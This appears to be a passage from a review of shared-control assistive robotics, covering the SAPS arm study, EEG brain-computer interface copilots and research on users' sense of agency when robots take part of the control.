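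The pilot also controls the gripper separately. After the pilot opens or closes it, the system temporarily prevents the VLA model from undoing that choice, which reduces accidental drops.

Fourteen able-bodied people used a gamepad to do two tasks in simulation. Thirteen of them also used it to control a real arm, seen through a webcam, in two more tasks: stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. The fourteenth had trouble with the hardware. Participants made three attempts at each task with each method, without knowing which method was active. Each cell in the table gives the result in simulation, then on the real arm. Workload is on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better, and times cover only successful attempts.

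| | Manual control | Cosine | Equal blending | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 44.0% / 34.5% | 75.0% / 67.2% | 44.0% / 64.3% | 65.5% / 77.4% |
| Average time | 23.2 s / 42.4 s | 20.3 s / 36.1 s | 17.8 s / 34.4 s | 21.4 s / 37.8 s |
| Time with pilot's input | 100% / 100% | 42.9% / 43.0% | 46.5% / 45.4% | 32.2% / 44.3% |
| Workload | 49.0 / 53.8 | 31.1 / 41.2 | 53.1 / 38.5 | 32.2 / 36.2 |

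The VLA model by itself succeeded only 8.3% of the time, both in simulation and on the real arm. All three rules had significantly higher success rates than manual control on the real arm, but only the cosine rule did in simulation.

Equal blending failed to help in simulation partly because one task required the pilot to keep moving against the model. When their commands are equal and opposite, an equal blend leaves the arm where it is. The 20.8% reduction in workload that the abstract reports for SAPS in simulation is an average over the three rules, so it doesn't show that workload was higher with equal blending than with manual control.

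These gains are much larger than Assistron's, mainly because manual control was much worse. People with only a joystick completed 96% of Assistron's subtasks, but they had seven minutes for five of them. SAPS participants had 50 seconds for each attempt on the real arm, and an attempt ended if anything fell over. In a separate simulated test, tripling the standard time limit raised the share of subtasks an expert completed under manual control from 47% to 87%.

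Experts also needed to correct the model less often. On ten simulated tasks with altered layouts or instructions, π0.5 succeeded 15% of the time alone and 93% to 97% with an expert's help, depending on the rule. The expert gave commands in 11% to 30% of time steps. Manual control succeeded slightly more often, at 98.8%, but took 46 seconds on average, compared with 11 to 13 seconds for SAPS.

### An experienced user who preferred manual control

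Neither of these user studies included disabled participants, but Zhou and colleagues also tested SAPS with a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia. He operated large joysticks and buttons with his remaining shoulder movement and had a lot of experience with robot arms. On the real arm, SAPS reduced his task times by 15.5% with no change in success. In simulation, it shortened them by 16.9% and raised his success rate by 8.3%.

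He still ranked manual control first in both settings. On the real arm, he rated its workload at 27.5, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the three SAPS rules. None of the 13 able-bodied participants chose manual control as their favourite on the real arm.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that his preference came from his unusual skill at manual control. He also received no training with SAPS and did not know which rule was active, so he had little chance to learn how the arm would respond to a push.

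*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) studied a robot controlled at home through electrical signals from the user's muscles. With practice, the user learned to place objects where the camera could see them and to ask for a "cup with lid" instead of a "cup". By the last day, shared autonomy was faster than manual control, with a similar workload and higher usability ratings. It saved the most time on trips through several rooms. When the user could see an object well, manual control was sometimes just as fast.

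### Brain signals with a copilot

Even an awkward joystick gives a fairly clean signal. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, needs no surgery, but its signal is weak and noisy. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Lee and colleagues added AI copilots to compensate. The participants were three people without motor impairments and a man whose legs were paralysed by a spinal cord injury.

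A neural network and a Kalman filter, which smooths noisy estimates over time, turned EEG signals into movement of a cursor or robot arm. In the cursor task, participants had up to 24 seconds to reach each of eight targets and had to hold the cursor on it for half a second. The copilot improved the paralysed man's performance by a factor of 3.9 and the other participants' by 2.1, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. (An earlier abstract, in *Data* (2025), the record of the study's dataset, put his improvement at 4.3.)

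The copilot inferred the intended target from the decoder's current output, the history of control, the surroundings and the way the task works, study co-author Sangjoon Lee explained in *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (Hart, 2025). Lee and colleagues trained the cursor copilot, a network with a memory, using PPO for 1.2 million steps. A memory is especially useful here because many noisy commands together can reveal a direction, even though each one reveals little about the target.

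The arm's copilot used a simpler method. A camera and an object detector located the blocks and the crosses that marked where to put them. When the participant steered the arm to within 2.54 centimetres of a block, the arm picked it up by itself, and it put the block down by itself when steered equally close to a cross. The participant therefore chose the target by steering towards it. Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 centimetres apart, so the copilot was unlikely to confuse them.

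Taking the arm's direction of movement into account, as well as its position, didn't help. An earlier version of the copilot did this in four of the paralysed man's seven trials with a sequence of four blocks. Twice it failed to put a block down on a target the arm had reached, and once it picked up the wrong block. Direction is useful evidence when people steer well, but a direction decoded from EEG may be too noisy to add much to position.

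In a test with one block at a time, the paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 with it. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed man could also complete the four-block task with the copilot, in about six and a half minutes. In that task, he could pick up a misplaced block and try again.

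These results are less general than they look because of how participants were selected. Lee and colleagues tested two other people with paralysed legs for a day but didn't continue, because attempted leg movements produced too little change in their EEG. The researchers say other movements might have worked. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), notes that the study included only one patient and that its tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life.

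A system can also use the brain signal only to choose an action and leave the movement to the robot. In an interface that Zhang and colleagues tested on 18 healthy people, the user looks at an object for three seconds, then imagines pushing with the left arm for "Place" or pulling with the right for "Use". A specially trained version of π0.5 then carries out the action. The EEG decoder was right only about 70% of the time in offline tests, but accuracy rose to 86% in use because the system waited for three matching predictions in a row and let people cancel. It also displayed each choice for five seconds, and looking away during that time switched it to the opposite action. The robot completed 144 of 146 steps, so nearly all the difficulty was in communicating the choice.

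*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reads the brain signal once and keeps the resulting goal fixed while a learned policy moves the arm. In tests with recordings from a monkey's brain, a simulated arm picked up the intended cube in 81% of 132 scenes, but nobody controlled the arm live. Li and colleagues point out that a wrong goal can last for the whole attempt, however smoothly the arm moves, whereas an error in a continuous signal affects one part of the movement and later signals may correct it.

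### When people notice the robot's share

Collier and colleagues raised the robot's share of control from 0 to 100% in even steps while holding the goal fixed. None of the other studies here did this. As the robot's share rose, the 24 participants' sense of agency fell and their paths became shorter.

Follow-up tests suggested that changes in assistance affected felt control more in the middle of the range than near either end. Participants also compared pairs of attempts and judged which had more assistance. Most noticed a difference of 20 percentage points, but at 10 points the majority thought the two were equal. A designer could perhaps add a little assistance without users noticing, though that might also hide from them how much of the work is theirs.

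Longer paths correlated with a stronger sense of agency, but the robot's share of control affected both. Its commands always pointed straight at the goal, so a larger share shortened the path almost by definition. The correlation therefore doesn't show that efficient movement itself makes people feel less in control. In some attempts where the robot had a high share, the path was nearly as short as possible and the agency score was still above the neutral point.

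Collier and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used either manual control or full autonomy for three weeks. Full autonomy took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. The man with quadriplegia who tried SAPS had a similar preference.

### What following means when the machine acts first

The usual measures of how closely a copilot follows its pilot apply only when the pilot gives a command. Under SAPS's takeover rule, the arm carries out every movement command exactly, so the copilot's intervention rate is zero whenever the pilot is steering. But the VLA model moved the real arm by itself more than half the time. The racing drivers who felt more in control with small, frequent corrections were steering throughout, so their ratings can't show how people feel about movements they never commanded.

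When the robot acts by default, doing nothing becomes a kind of command. In Collier and colleagues' experiment, the arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, even when the robot's share of control was 100%, so letting go stopped it. With Assistron and SAPS, the arm carries on when the pilot lets go, and neither system can tell a satisfied pilot from one who hasn't noticed a mistake or can't reach the joystick. At 10 centimetres a second, the top speed of Collier and colleagues' arm, an arm moves 10 centimetres while a pilot takes one second to react.

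The 2018 copilot also flew by itself when players released the keys, but it had no information about the flags, so at worst it hovered or landed in a random place. A VLA model that misinterprets an instruction, however, can competently carry out the wrong task.

The meaning of a push changes too. Suppose the arm is moving forward at 5 centimetres a second and drifting left at 2, and the pilot pushes right at 2. This could mean "go right" or "stop drifting". With takeover, the push means "go right", so the arm stops moving forward and goes right. The cosine rule does almost the same, because the push partly opposes the arm's movement. Equal blending removes the drift but halves the forward speed. If the pilot wanted to stop the drift, only adding the push to the model's action gives exactly the right result. This is Schaff and Walter's residual formula with the roles reversed, so that the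 person corrects the machine.

A pilot's command could describe the whole movement they want or only a correction to what the arm is already doing. Assistron's formula treats each command as a noisy measurement of the whole movement. The model's own predictions may keep the arm moving forward, but the designer has still assumed that the pilot is steering the arm, not correcting it.

When the user speaks an instruction or the system reads a goal from their brain signals, the robot arm can also follow the user by taking any route to the right goal. This suits someone who finds every movement tiring, but not the participant in Javdani and colleagues' study who wanted to reach the right object by a different path.

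People may still feel in control of a machine that acts alone if they decided beforehand how it should behave. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), participants rated their sense of agency for robots with four levels of autonomy. They largely kept that sense when they had programmed the robot themselves, even though it acted autonomously. Having a third party program or operate the robot also affected how much agency they felt. For risky tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, participants had a significantly stronger preference for robots that prioritized their control. A single default may therefore be wrong even for one user, who might want the arm to put away cups on its own but wait for a command before touching the child's food.
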